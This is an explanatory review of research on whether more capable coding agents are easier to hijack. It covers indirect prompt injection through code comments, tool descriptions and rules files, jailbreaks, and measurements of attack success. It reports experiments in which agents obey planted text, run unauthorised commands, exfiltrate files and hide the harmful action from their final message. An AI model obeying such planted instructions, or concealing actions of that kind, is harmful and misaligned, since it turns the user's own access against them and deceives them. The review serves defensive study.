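# Do more capable coding agents become easier to talk into harmful actions?

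## What does it mean to talk a coding agent into a harmful action?

A coding agent is a language model that reads a software project, runs commands and edits files in a loop until it has finished a task for its user. Programmers use coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI to fix bugs, write features and review other people's changes. The agent has much of the user's access to the machine, so a person who can steer the agent can act on that machine without breaking into it.

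An attacker can steer an agent with words alone, either by planting text in a file that the agent will read or by being the user and offering a plausible reason for a harmful request. Models have become much better at programming and at following instructions, but it is unclear whether this helps attackers. A better model carries out instructions more faithfully, possibly including an attacker's, but it may also be better at noticing that something is wrong.

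### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. The harness is the program around it that supplies its tools, permissions and context. Anthropic's user guide *How Claude Code works* uses the term for Claude Code itself, not the Claude models that run inside it. The harness also determines how much the agent may do without approval. In Claude Code's manual mode, the user approves every file edit and shell command, while in auto mode a separate classifier reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones.

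*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that OpenAI's harness runs. The harness puts the user's request into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model outputs either a tool call, such as a command to run, or a final message to the user, which ends the cycle. The harness executes each tool call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again.

Suppose a volunteer maintains a small program that emails reminders to library members, and she tells a coding agent, "The reminders show the wrong weekday. Please fix it."

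1. The harness sends her request to the model, together with its standing instructions and a list of tools. The model asks to run the project's tests.
2. The harness runs them. One test fails, and the error message names the file that handles dates. The harness adds the message to the prompt.
3. The model asks to read that file, and its whole text goes into the prompt. The text includes a comment from an earlier programmer: anyone who changes this file should also rebuild the sample calendar, using a script in the next folder.
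4. The model requests an edit that corrects the weekday. It then asks to run the calendar script.
5. The harness runs the script and the tests. The tests pass, and the model writes a short message to say that the bug is fixed.

The volunteer never mentioned the calendar. The agent rebuilt it because of a sentence in a file, and she would probably be glad. Software projects contain many sentences like that, in comments, contributor guides and error messages that suggest a fix. Claude Code loads a file of project-specific instructions at the start of each session. An agent that acted only on what the user typed would be safer from planted text but much less useful.

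Now suppose a stranger wrote the comment, and the script sends him the volunteer's passwords. The loop is unchanged, so the comment enters the prompt by the same path, and the model has to judge whether it is an instruction to follow, a piece of information or an attack.

Older software can handle this problem more reliably. A database, for example, can accept a query and a customer's name through separate channels, so that it never executes the name as a command. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in 2025, argues that language models have no such boundary because they only predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far. Harnesses do label the parts of the input. Bolin lists four roles for the items in an initial prompt (system, developer, user and assistant, in falling order of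 priority), and tool output is marked as tool output. But the labels are part of the same input, and a model follows them only as far as it has been trained to. The roles also don't always distinguish between sources, since Codex places instructions it has gathered from several sources under the user's role, next to the message the user typed.

### Planted text and dishonest users

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term indirect prompt injection for planting instructions in material that a model will later retrieve, such as a web page, an email or a code repository. The user is innocent and often the victim, whereas in the first months of public chatbots, people who worried about malicious prompts mostly had a malicious user in mind.

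The result is usually some form of goal hijacking, a term that *Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022) applied to attacks on GPT-3. The model pursues an attacker's goal instead of the user's, or alongside it. The second case deserves more attention with coding agents, because a user who sees that the agent has fixed the bug has little reason to look further. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition built around this possibility. In one kind of scenario, an agent is asked to fix a bug, and planted text tells it to insert a backdoor. Attackers had to make the agent carry out the harmful action and, in nearly every scenario, keep any sign of it out of the agent's closing message.

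A jailbreak is a prompt by which a user gets a model to do something it was trained to refuse for safety reasons. The victim is typically a third party. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, distinguishes jailbreaks, which disguise a malicious request as benign, from prompt injections, which disguise outside input as an instruction with authority.

The two attacks therefore test different kinds of judgement. Planted text may contain an ordinary request, so the agent has to work out where the request came from. For example, *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), includes sending an innocuous email to an untrusted recipient among the attacker's goals. The only thing wrong with such an email is that the user did not ask for it. In a jailbreak, the request comes from the user, and the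 agent has to work out what it is for. Both abilities are called intent recognition, but a model could improve at one and not the other, so evidence about planted text does not settle how a model will respond to dishonest users. Some cases combine features of both attacks. Greshake and colleagues mention users who copy text from an attacker's website and paste it into a chatbot, in which case the user sends the request but the goal behind it is the attacker's.

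### Counting successes

Researchers measure an agent's resistance by its attack success rate, the share of attack attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. They usually report it alongside utility, the share of the user's legitimate tasks that the agent completes. Many studies take their definitions from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test environment of office, travel and banking tasks. It pairs users' tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 test cases, and a program checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal. *AgentDojo* measures utility both with and without an attack.

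An attack success rate means little without the utility figure, since an agent that does nothing resists every attack. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a defence called PIGuard lowered the success rate of a fixed set of attacks on DeepSeek-v4-Pro from under 10% to zero, but it also lowered utility from 89.5% to 54.4%. Inaction can also lower the success rate when there is no defence. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), no attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 under the default system prompt. In the logs, the agent often put off financial actions when the request left out details, which accounted for part of the perfect score. The experimenters therefore changed the prompt to tell the agent that it had enough information to act.

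Success rates from different studies are harder to compare than they look. In *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) planted instructions in files of coding rules and reported success rates between 41% and 84% against the coding editors Cursor and GitHub Copilot. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, the rate for coding agents was 2.51%. This gap doesn't show that coding agents had become that much safer in the meantime, since both studies included Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

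The difference comes largely from what each team counted. Liu and colleagues placed 314 prepared attack texts in files that the editors treat as guidance, switched on automatic approval of commands, and counted an attack as successful if the editor ran the unauthorised command. Dziemian and colleagues counted every distinct attempt by 464 competitors, including failed drafts, and most successes required concealment as well as harm. The choice of attacks affects the success rate even when the model and the scenarios stay the same. During the competition, 8.5% of attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded. When the organisers replayed a selection of attacks that had already worked on at least one model, 45% succeeded.

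The number of tries behind each reported success varies too. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine a published claim that one jailbreak method beat another by 89% to 31%. The winning method had drawn 392 responses to each request and needed only one to succeed, whereas the losing method had drawn a single response. If each try has an independent chance *p* of success, then the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is

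1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

With *p* at 1%, this comes to about 60% for 90 tries and 98% for 392, even though the attack has not improved.

A person or a program then has to decide which responses count as successes. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested a jailbreak that translates requests into less widely spoken languages. Its success rate was 96.0% when any response without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, and 2.7% when a second language model judged whether the response was specific and convincing. They also read 50 responses from one of the three target models, and 31 only translated the request back into English.

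A judge's errors distort comparisons between models most when they differ from one model to another. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each comply exactly half the time and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. The judge overcounts compliance for one system and undercounts it for the other, so the measured rates are 60% and 46%. If a judge misread stronger models' output more often, it could similarly produce a trend with capability where none exists. Checking the agent's actions with a program, as AgentDojo does, removes much of this problem, but the check records a failed attack when an agent accepts a planted instruction and then carries it out badly, which weaker agents do more often.

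The most useful comparisons are therefore those in which one team ran the same attacks on several models, using the same harness, number of tries and test of success. Even then, the ranking of the models is more informative than the percentages.

### What "easier" can mean

Saying that an agent is easier to talk into harm can mean that each attempt is more likely to work, that a determined attacker needs fewer attempts, or that the agent does more damage once it complies. The first is the main question here, because most comparisons between models measure it and it depends most directly on the model's judgement. The number of attempts also depends on the attacker's patience and skill, and the damage depends on what the agent has permission to do.

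The chance of success varies between attempts, so the average rate alone doesn't determine how many attempts an attacker will need. If every attempt had the same 0.5% chance, an attacker would need 200 on average; at 8.5%, he would need about 12. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate in the competition, 0.5%, but competitors found at least one working attack in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted and none in the other 24. Because a single average hides that split, some researchers also measure success over repeated attempts. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) uses "Success@N", the share of test cases in which at least one of N separate attempts succeeds.

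The amount of damage can vary independently of both. David C's rule of thumb is to imagine the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. For a coding agent with a command line, that includes most of what the user could do at the keyboard. CAISI points out that an average success rate counts every attack equally, though its five test goals ranged from the innocuous email to a scheme in which the agent copies the user's largest files to a stranger, deletes the originals and sends a ransom note. A newer agent could be talked into harmful actions less often than an older one and still do more harm in total, if its users trust it with more tools and it can complete a long plan.

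### Measuring capability

"More capable" needs to be defined as carefully as "easier". The oldest measure of capability is parameter count, the number of adjustable values in a model. It works well for comparing models that one developer trained in the same way at several sizes, but badly across developers, because a small recent model can outperform a large old one and companies seldom publish the parameter counts of their leading models.

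General benchmarks allow wider comparisons. Dziemian and colleagues used GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, to examine whether stronger models resisted planted text better. But answering science questions is quite different from reading an unfamiliar code repository. Utility is a closer measure of that skill because it records how many of the user's tasks the agent completes in the same setting as the attacks. Debenedetti and colleagues plotted attack success against utility. However, utility doesn't depend on the model alone, since a different harness or a more cautious system prompt can change it.

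People who say that newer models are safer or more dangerous often use release date as a measure of capability. It is the least precise of these measures, because a developer who releases a stronger model has usually changed its safety training as well. A drop in attack success from one release to the next could come from the added capability or from the new safety training.

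## Why could greater capability make hijacking easier or harder?

A more capable coding agent understands more of what it reads, makes fewer mistakes with its tools, keeps track of longer tasks and has a better idea of what its user wants. Some of these improvements help an attacker who has planted text in a file, and others help the user, so there are good theoretical arguments both that hijacking gets easier and that it gets harder.

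### Why it could get easier

In the library example, the agent followed an instruction in a comment to rebuild the sample calendar. A weaker agent might have overlooked the comment or run the wrong script. An agent that is better at finding and following a project's instructions will also be better at following planted ones, unless it can tell them apart. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) call this the "Paradox of Capability" in *When the Manual Lies*. They hid instructions in the descriptions of an agent's tools and ran eight models from 2024 and 2025 in the same harness. GPT-4o carried out the hidden instructions in 99.7% of runs and the smaller Qwen3 32B in 72.3%. They explain that the smaller model sometimes "failed safely" because it could not follow all the steps. That fits the results only loosely, since Qwen3 32B obeyed 96% of the instructions to inject code but just 15% of those to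 run commands.

Better tool use also helps the attacker. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, found stronger models more vulnerable and attributed this to their better tool calling and instruction following. Attacks in that benchmark succeed only if the agent makes a working tool call, so an agent that often gets its tool calls wrong is hard to hijack.

*RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that incompetence protects users. The study tested computer-use agents, which operate a desktop through the screen, mouse and keyboard, and recorded separately whether an agent attempted the attacker's goal and whether it succeeded. GPT-4o attempted the goal in 92% of test cases and achieved it in 66%. The gap was widest for stealing the contents of a file, which takes several steps. On two of the three platforms, GPT-4o attempted the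 theft in 73% and 88% of cases but never succeeded. A more competent agent with the same judgement would have done much more damage.

Multi-step attacks on small models also fail more often than single-step ones. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) used malicious web pages to make an agent built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 send out a secret. The attack worked in about 99% of runs when it needed only one request, and in about 77% when the agent had to coordinate several.

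### Why it could get harder

The opposing argument is that greater capability makes hijacking harder, because an agent that obeys planted text has misunderstood its task. An agent asked to fix a weekday has no reason to send anyone passwords. To recognize this, it needs to keep track of who wrote what, work out what the user wants and predict what an action will do. Programming well requires much the same abilities, so an agent that cannot tell that a script uploads passwords will also miss ordinary bugs.

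Liu, Tang and colleagues saw some of this in the agents' written reasoning. In a minority of runs, mostly with Claude models, the agent noticed that a tool's description asked for a login key unrelated to the user's request, and it declined to use the tool. Some DeepSeek and Claude agents noticed a problem only after carrying out the hidden instruction, when they saw that the result contradicted the user's goal. They then tried to undo the action, which can restore a deleted file but can't make a stolen password secret again.

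The argument is weakest on whether models can keep track of who wrote what. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) studied this in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* using probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's internal state. They trained the probes on identical passages with different labels (user, tool output and so on), so the probes could learn only the label's effect on that state. They then labelled text that sounded like a user as tool output. In four models, the probes still gave a 76–88% probability that the text came from the user, and never more than 20% that it came from a tool. This confusion also predicted behaviour. Over 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the success rate was 2% for the planted commands that the probe scored as least like the user's and 70% for those it scored as most like the user's.

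Ye and colleagues conclude that when models resist, they do so mostly by recognising familiar attacks. A more capable model may recognise more of them, but this protects it less well than knowing who is speaking, because an attacker can write something new. The study's probes covered models of roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the finding does not rule out that larger models, or models trained differently, are better at tracking who is speaking.

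### A model with three factors

The two arguments are compatible, because they concern different steps on the way to a successful attack. The agent has to read the planted text as an instruction, decide to comply and then carry the instruction out:

chance of hijack = chance the text is read as an instruction × chance of complying given that × chance of carrying the action out given compliance.

The first factor covers only reading and comprehension. An agent that recognises an instruction and realises it came from a stranger has a high first factor and, if it takes the source into account when deciding what to do, a low second one. The numbers below are hypothetical.

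| Hypothetical agent | Reads text as an instruction | Complies | Carries it out | Hijacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| Middling | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.38 |
| Strong | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.10 |

The weak and strong agents have the same attack success rate for different reasons. The weak agent usually complies but fails to complete the task, while the strong agent usually refuses a task it could complete. If an attacker simplified the task until the weak agent could complete it as reliably as the strong one, the weak agent's attack success rate would rise from 0.10 to 0.46.

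The example also shows how hijacking can rise with capability and then fall. The rate rises as long as the gains in reading and execution outweigh the drop in compliance. Between the weak and middling agents, reading improves by a factor of 1.5 and execution by a factor of 3, while compliance barely falls, so the rate roughly quadruples. But neither reading nor execution can exceed 1, and perfecting both would less than double the middling agent's rate. So among agents that already read and execute well, differences in hijacking have to come almost entirely from compliance.

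*Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (2024) reported that attack success rose with an agent's utility and then fell. It attributes the fall to more frequent refusals by the most capable models. In one kind of attack, GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 3% of the time and attacks on it succeeded 98% of the time, while GPT-4o refused 20% of the time and attacks on it succeeded 60% of the time. Refusals can explain only part of the drop in attack success, since the refusal rates differ by 17 points and the success rates by 38.

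### Separating the factors in real agents

An ordinary attack success rate measures only the product of these factors, so some experimenters try to remove the ones unrelated to judgement. *MobileWorldSafety* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate phone apps, leaves out cases in which the agent was too weak to reach the planted text, so that incompetence does not count as safety. Liao and colleagues started most of their tests on the page that contained the attack.

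They also ran 50 attacks from the start of the task and sorted the outcomes by hand. Their counts give a rough estimate of each factor. The first column of figures in this table shows only whether the agent reached the planted text. An agent that ignored the text counts as not attempting the attack.

| Agent | Reached the text | Attempted the attack, if reached | Completed it, if attempted | Attack success rate |
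|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 35 of 50 | 32 of 35 | 25 of 32 | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 of 46 | 39 of 44 | 38 of 39 | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 25 of 25 | 50% |

The results for Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.6 are close to the hypothetical pattern. Attacks succeeded at the same rate against both models, but Sonnet 3.7 mostly escaped by getting lost or failing to finish, and it never identified an attack. Opus 4.6 identified an attack in all 25 cases where it escaped. The sample is small, and Liao and colleagues chose these attacks because they had worked best in earlier tests. Anthropic had also strengthened its defences for Opus 4.6, so the model's lower compliance may be due more to defensive training than to capability.

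Execution failures still explain some of the differences between current coding agents. *The Agent in the Middle* (2026) examines attacks that reach web applications through Claude Code, Codex or Grok Build. Of 40 attacks that could have worked, each agent stopped at most two. The agents stopped these attacks by failing to execute them correctly, and similar failures disrupted their legitimate work. No agent stopped an attack by selectively refusing malicious requests.

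### Detecting planted text and acting on it

An agent may obey foreign text because it has not detected that the text is foreign, or despite having detected it. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) looked for this difference inside models, mainly Qwen-2.5-7B. Each of that model's 28 layers updates an internal state, a long list of numbers for every token. The state after the last layer determines what the model writes next.

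They first tested whether the state differs between instructions and data. They wrote 1,440 prompts in which the same command, such as a sum to calculate, was either the user's request or part of a note the user wanted summarised. A probe distinguished the two with a score of 0.924, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. To make sure the probe was not relying on quotation marks, they switched which kind of prompt the marks were associated with between training and testing. A classifier given only surface features, such as length and punctuation, scored 0.508.

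They then tested whether the component of the model's state along the direction that separates instructions from data affects which tool the model chooses. They ran the model on 100 pairs of requests, each with one request for the weather and one for a calculation. Just before the model named a tool in one run, they replaced this component with the one from the other run, a technique called activation patching. The swap never changed the choice of tool at layers 8, 12 or 16, but it changed the choice in 82% of pairs at layer 18 and 98% at layer 22. Swapping everything except this component changed the choice in at most 7% of pairs.

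So the model's state contains the distinction in earlier layers than those where altering it affects the action. The model passes through all of these layers for every token, so their order does not show that the distinction comes at an earlier step in its reasoning. Both requests in each pair came from the user, so the experiment shows what influences the choice of a tool, not how an attack succeeds.

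Yu and colleagues also tested real attacks from AgentDojo's workplace-chat tasks. Shifting the state away from "instruction" along the same direction reduced the attack success rate only from 34.6% to 33.8%. They then calculated a different direction by comparing runs in which the agent had been hijacked with runs in which it had resisted. Shifting the state along that direction reduced the rate to 21.2%. The information that separates instructions from data could be read from the state, but it did not determine whether the agent obeyed.

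Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, found a similar gap in far larger models. They trained probes to detect whether the latest tool output contained an attack, and tested them on eight models with between 2 billion and 2.8 trillion parameters. The probe scored 0.979 on the smallest model and 0.977 on the largest. If even a 2-billion-parameter model encodes this information, having it cannot by itself explain why stronger models resist attacks. However, a probe is trained to find the information, and the model itself may not use it. In many cases where the probe detected an attack, the agent did not mention the risk in its written reasoning, or mentioned it and went ahead.

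The signal becomes useful when it is used to influence the model's next action. Dong and colleagues used the probe to trigger a short warning in the model's reasoning. On a set of difficult attacks, this cut the success rate against Qwen3.5-27B from 34.6% to zero, while utility fell only from 92.4% to 89.7%.

Neither team's results show that this connection improves steadily with size. Yu and colleagues ran the same set of synthetic attacks on five sizes of Qwen-2.5. The success rate was 32.1% at 0.5 billion parameters, 37.5% at 1.5 billion, 37.1% at 3 billion, 47.0% at 7 billion and 42.5% at 14 billion. The 4.5-point drop between the two largest models could be chance, since the set had 480 prompts, or it could be because they ran the 14-billion model with quantized weights (stored at lower precision to save memory). Llama-3.1-8B, which is nearly the same size as the 7-billion Qwen model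 and did equally well on clean prompts, had a rate of 27.1%. That gap is wider than any between the Qwen sizes, so something other than parameter count, probably training, matters a great deal.

### Would a perfect instruction-follower obey every injection?

*Silent Egress* gives the most extreme version of the argument that greater capability makes hijacking easier. Lan and colleagues tested one small model and argue that their results may understate the risk from larger ones. They write that "a perfectly instruction-following model would carry out injected instructions exactly as written."

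The argument that better instruction-following makes hijacking easier assumes that following instructions well means obeying any text phrased as an instruction. Suppose the user asks for a summary of a web page, the system prompt says to treat web content as data, and the page contains an instruction to send out a password. The agent can't obey both the system prompt and the page, so "perfect instruction-following" is undefined until someone specifies whose instructions count. If it means obeying only those entitled to instruct the agent, a perfect instruction-follower would ignore the page's instruction, and better instruction-following would make hijacking harder.

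The experiments in *Silent Egress* give some support to the second reading. When Lan and colleagues added a rule to the system prompt that only the user's instructions count, the agent sent out the secret in 20 of 30 runs instead of every run. In the other ten, the small model was still following an instruction, this time the operator's. Wrapping the web content in tags marking it as untrusted made no difference.

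If stronger models are better at obeying the right party, such a rule should help them more. Dong and colleagues tried a similar instruction on three sizes of Qwen3.5:

| Model | Utility without attack | Attack success rate | With the added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 50.7% | 7.7% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 93.8% | 43.2% | 31.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 92.4% | 34.6% | 3.4% |

The smallest model was rarely hijacked, but it also completed only half of the users' tasks, and the instruction did not help it. The instruction helped the largest model by far the most. Three models from one family are limited evidence, and the 27-billion-parameter model followed a third of the attacks when it was not given the instruction. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that better instruction-following must favour the attacker.

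A weaker version of the argument still holds. Lan and colleagues also point out that planted text can present a harmful action as part of the user's task. A rule about whom to obey does not fully solve this problem, because users often want an agent to follow instructions that somebody else wrote, like the comment about the calendar. The agent has to guess which of those instructions its user would endorse, and an attacker can try to write one that seems to qualify.

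## What did the first experiments that found better models easier to hijack measure?

Between 2022 and 2025, several teams reported that better language models were easier to hijack, but their experiments measured different things. The earliest tested only what a model wrote, so an attack succeeded as soon as the model obeyed it. Later experiments used agents, which had to carry out the attacker's instructions with tools, so an attack could also fail because a weak agent tried to follow the instructions and made mistakes.

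### Attacks on plain text

Perez and Ribeiro named goal hijacking in November 2022 and tested it on small applications built on GPT-3, such as a grammar corrector. They took prompts for 35 applications from OpenAI's examples page. The attacker was the application's user, who replaced the normal input, such as a sentence to correct, with an order to drop the task and print a particular phrase. The attack succeeded if the model printed that phrase.

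Perez and Ribeiro tried the attack on five OpenAI models:

| Model | Parameters | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| text-ada-001 | 350 million | 13.8% |
| text-babbage-001 | 1.3 billion | 29.5% |
| text-curie-001 | 6.7 billion | 23.8% |
| text-davinci-001 | 175 billion | 30.5% |
| text-davinci-002 | 175 billion | 58.6% |

The strongest model was the easiest to hijack, but size explains little of this. From text-ada-001 to text-davinci-001, the number of parameters increased 500-fold and the hijacking rate rose by 17 percentage points, nearly all of it in the first step up in size. The rate almost doubled between the two davinci models, which are the same size, so a change in training probably caused that increase.

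The attack may also have suited text-davinci-002 in particular. Perez and Ribeiro varied the wording of the attack and the row of characters that separated it from the rest of the prompt. The 58.6% in the table is their result for the best separator, so they seem to have tuned the attack on text-davinci-002 and then tried the tuned version on the weaker models.

Printing a phrase takes almost no skill, so the differences, at least among the larger models, must have come from whether the model treated the order as an instruction and followed it. Compliance also depended somewhat on what the phrase said. The attack succeeded 70.0% of the time with a harmless phrase and 49.3% of the time with a violent one.

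The next experiment covered far more models. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest for tasks on which language models get worse as they get larger. One of the 11 winning entries, Prompt Injection, tells the model to repeat or capitalise each sentence it receives and not to follow any instructions inside the sentences. Several ordinary sentences follow, each with the correct output. The last sentence is a command, such as to translate a word into Spanish, and the model should repeat or capitalise it like the others.

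McKenzie and colleagues did not score what the models wrote. They calculated the loss on the correct output,

loss = −ln *p*,

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to that output. A loss of zero is perfect. They compared models by training FLOPs, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them.

Performance improved with scale up to about 10²¹ training FLOPs and then got worse in every series of models. McKenzie and colleagues think that the smallest models could not do the copying task, that somewhat larger ones followed the pattern of the examples, and that the largest began to obey the command in the last sentence. Training models to follow instructions appeared to make the problem worse. At large scale, the highest losses came from a GPT-3 series fine-tuned on highly rated outputs and an Anthropic series trained on human preferences.

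This is better evidence about obedience than most later experiments offer, because an attack could count even if the model did not carry out the command. A small model that could not copy a sentence got a high loss whether or not the command affected it, whereas in most tests of agents, incompetence makes a model look safe.

However, the loss does not show how often the large models obeyed. If one model gives the correct output a probability of 10% and a larger model gives it 0.1%, the loss triples, from 2.3 to 6.9, although both models would nearly always write something else. McKenzie and colleagues note that inverse scaling can also occur when models become more confident in the same wrong answers. Similarly, if the probability of the correct output drops from 95% to 60%, the loss rises tenfold, from 0.05 to 0.51, although both models would still usually copy the sentence.

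The loss also does not distinguish obeying the command from refusing it or asking what it means. This matters most for the Anthropic models trained as chatbots. They were designed for prompts formatted as dialogue, but McKenzie and colleagues gave them the same raw text as the other models and acknowledge that this may have affected the results.

### Larger models and clearer prompts

When performance falls as models get larger, it may improve again if they get large enough. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran the 11 winning tasks on Google's PaLM models. The largest had 540 billion parameters and about five times the training compute of any model in the original contest results. On six of the tasks, performance fell with size and then recovered. They tentatively suggest that each task contains an easier, misleading one, which medium-sized models get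 good at, and that only larger models can ignore it and do the real task.

Unlike those six tasks, Prompt Injection was one of four on which PaLM kept getting worse up to the largest model. That model used roughly 2,500 times as much compute as the point where the contest's curves had turned down. So the best-known result about U-shaped scaling does not apply to this task in its original form.

When Wei and colleagues added one worked example to the prompt, performance now fell and then recovered as model size increased, although the largest model still did little or no better than the 1-billion-parameter model. The prompt already showed ordinary sentences and their correct copies, but the added example came from the task's own dataset, so it showed the model how to treat a command. The recovery suggests that the larger models could treat a command as text to copy, but needed to see that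 the user wanted this.

Sun and Miceli-Barone (2024), in *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models*, tested a more realistic task. They asked six families of models to translate 817 questions, and in the attacked version an order to answer the question instead preceded each one. They counted an output as a translation if it ended with a question mark. The trends under attack varied by family:

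| Models | Worked example in the prompt | Accuracy as the models got larger |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 and InstructGPT | Yes | Rose, then fell sharply, from English into German and French |
| Llama 2 | No | Fell |
| Llama 2 | Yes | Rose, in some cases after a slight dip |
| Llama 2-chat | With and without | Fell, then rose |
| T5 and FLAN-T5 | No | No clear trend |

Adding a single example to the prompt removed inverse scaling for Llama 2. GPT-3 and InstructGPT still became easier to hijack at the largest size, even though their prompts also contained an example. The study therefore doesn't show that an example or instruction tuning (training a model to follow instructions) reliably removes inverse scaling, though people sometimes cite it for that claim. Without an example, larger Llama 2 models also did worse on questions that contained no attack, so at least part of their decline was not caused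 by obeying an attacker.

The evidence on instruction tuning is also mixed. InstructGPT and Llama 2-chat were both instruction-tuned, but InstructGPT showed inverse scaling, while Llama 2-chat recovered at the largest size. Two later OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, reversed the decline although they were no larger than the biggest InstructGPT model. Sun and Miceli-Barone suggest that training on code may have helped them understand instructions.

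Perez and Ribeiro had found one of those two models, text-davinci-002, the easiest to hijack. Its results looked like evidence in 2022 that better models are more vulnerable, and in 2024 that they are less vulnerable. The two results don't contradict each other, because the task, the attack and the example in the prompt had all changed, and each result depends on these as well as on the model.

One finding supports the idea that better comprehension helps attackers. The models were easier to distract when the question and the attacker's order were in English, the language that dominated their training. Under attack, accuracy averaged 48.6% for translation from English into German and 62.9% from German into English. The two averages cover somewhat different sets of models, but Sun and Miceli-Barone describe the effect as consistent across families and sizes. Models may be more likely to detect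 and follow an order in a language they process well.

### Agents that obey and then fail

In 2024, Debenedetti and colleagues tested ten models on AgentDojo using the same attack, a planted message saying that another task had to come first. They found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack and called this a form of inverse scaling.

| Model | Utility without attack | Attack success rate |
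|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.2% | 33.9% |
| GPT-4o | 69.0% | 47.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66.6% | 11.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 63.4% | 28.6% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 53.1% | 26.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45.6% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 36.1% | 12.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 34.5% | 20.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 33.9% | 8.4% |
| Command-R+ | 25.4% | 1.0% |

The correlation between the two columns is about 0.73, which is strong for ten models. But most of it comes from the weak models. Among the five models that completed more than half of the users' tasks, the correlation is only about 0.28. Claude 3 Opus completed the third-most tasks but had a lower attack success rate than Gemini 1.5 Flash, which completed about half as many.

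Debenedetti and colleagues did not find the trend very surprising, noting that models with low utility often fail to carry out the attacker's goal even when the injection has worked. For example, the hardest goal in their travel tasks required the agent to book an expensive hotel and email the user's personal information to the attacker. GPT-4o often did one of the two but never both, so the benchmark recorded no successful attacks for that goal.

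The attack's success also depended heavily on its wording. Four phrasings of the injection had success rates from 3.7% to 57.7% against GPT-4o, a wider range than across the ten models in the table. The attack addressed each model by name, and using the wrong name roughly halved its success against GPT-4o. A ranking based on one phrasing may partly reflect which models that phrasing suits.

*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) measured separately whether an agent obeyed the attacker and whether the attack succeeded. It tested web agents on working copies of GitLab, a site where programmers share code, and Reddit, a discussion forum. The attacker could do only what an ordinary user could, such as post a comment. The attacker's 21 goals ranged from downvoting a post to deleting the user's project. Each goal was tested with two user tasks and two styles of injection, for a total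 of 84 cases.

A language model judged whether the agent had been diverted from the user's task, and a program checked whether the attacker had achieved their goal. The table converts the published percentages into counts and leaves out the runs with an added defensive prompt.

| Model and harness | Diverted, of 84 | Attack completed, of 84 | User's task completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
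| GPT-4o-mini, VisualWebArena | 29 | 2 | 75% |
| GPT-4o with screenshots, VisualWebArena | 36 | 3 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 v2, desktop harness | 49 | 5 | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, desktop harness | 45 | 3 | 61% |
| GPT-4o-mini, tool-calling loop | 45 | 0 | 30% |
| o1, tool-calling loop, system role | 72 | 14 | 70% |
| o1, tool-calling loop, developer role | 49 | 13 | 67% |

Every agent was easy to divert, but even o1, OpenAI's reasoning model, completed at most 14 attacks. Evtimov and colleagues call this failure to finish attacks "security by incompetence". They labelled GPT-4o's actions by hand and found that its first step after reading the injection served the attacker in nearly half the cases. After that, it often clicked on something irrelevant or returned to the user's task. The agents were also poor at ordinary work, and none completed more than 21% of a standard set of GitLab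 and Reddit tasks with no attacks.

Differences between the harnesses complicate the comparison between o1 and the other models. GPT-4o-mini was diverted in 29 cases in one harness and 45 in another. The fairest comparison is between GPT-4o-mini and o1 in the tool-calling loop. With the operator's instructions in the developer role, o1 was diverted only slightly more often than GPT-4o-mini, 49 times against 45, but it completed 13 attacks while GPT-4o-mini completed none. The difference in completed attacks is almost entirely due to o1 being better at carrying out an attack once diverted.

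When its instructions were in the system role, as GPT-4o-mini's were, o1 was diverted 72 times, much more often than the weaker model. But moving o1's instructions from one role to the other changed the number of diversions by 23, almost as much as the difference between the two models, while changing the number of completed attacks by only one. So the experiment is good evidence that o1 was better at carrying out attacks, and weaker evidence that it was more likely to start them.

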